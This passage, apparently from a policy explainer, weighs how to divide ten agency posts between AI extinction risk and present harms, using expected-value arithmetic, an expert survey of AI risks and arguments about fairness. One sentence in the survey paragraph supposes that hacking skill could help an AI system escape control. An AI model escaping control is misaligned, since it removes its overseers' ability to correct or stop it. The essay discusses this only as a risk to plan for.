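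An agency with ten posts to fill has to decide how to divide them between extinction risk and present harms. Richards and colleagues compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. But the case can be made without an infinite loss. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. Under Ng's hypothetical chance of 1 in 10 million, it is 800. People who disagree that much about the probability will disagree about how to divide the posts even if they share the same values.

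Funders also need to know what each post would achieve. A team that fixes a benefits system can count the families it has helped, which is an advantage for work on present harms. If a team could remove one ten-thousandth of a 1% risk of human extinction, it would save 8,000 lives on average, but nobody can measure a change that small. Still, a government that paid only for results it could count would never prepare for a disaster that hadn't happened before.

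Experts don't agree on an order of priority either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the leading risks stood out, but not even a third of the experts chose the top one. The list also doesn't divide neatly into present and future harms, because criminals already use AI to break into computers and the same skill could help an AI system escape control.

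Some of the remaining disagreement is about fairness. Present harms often fall on people with little money or power, such as the parents in the Dutch case, while extinction would kill everyone. *Mind the Gap!* uses the phrase "deferred justice" for the fear that these people will have to wait until someone has dealt with dangers that may never arrive. Someone who gives these people's claims extra weight could accept a high estimate of extinction risk and still want several of the ten posts to go to people who work on present harms.
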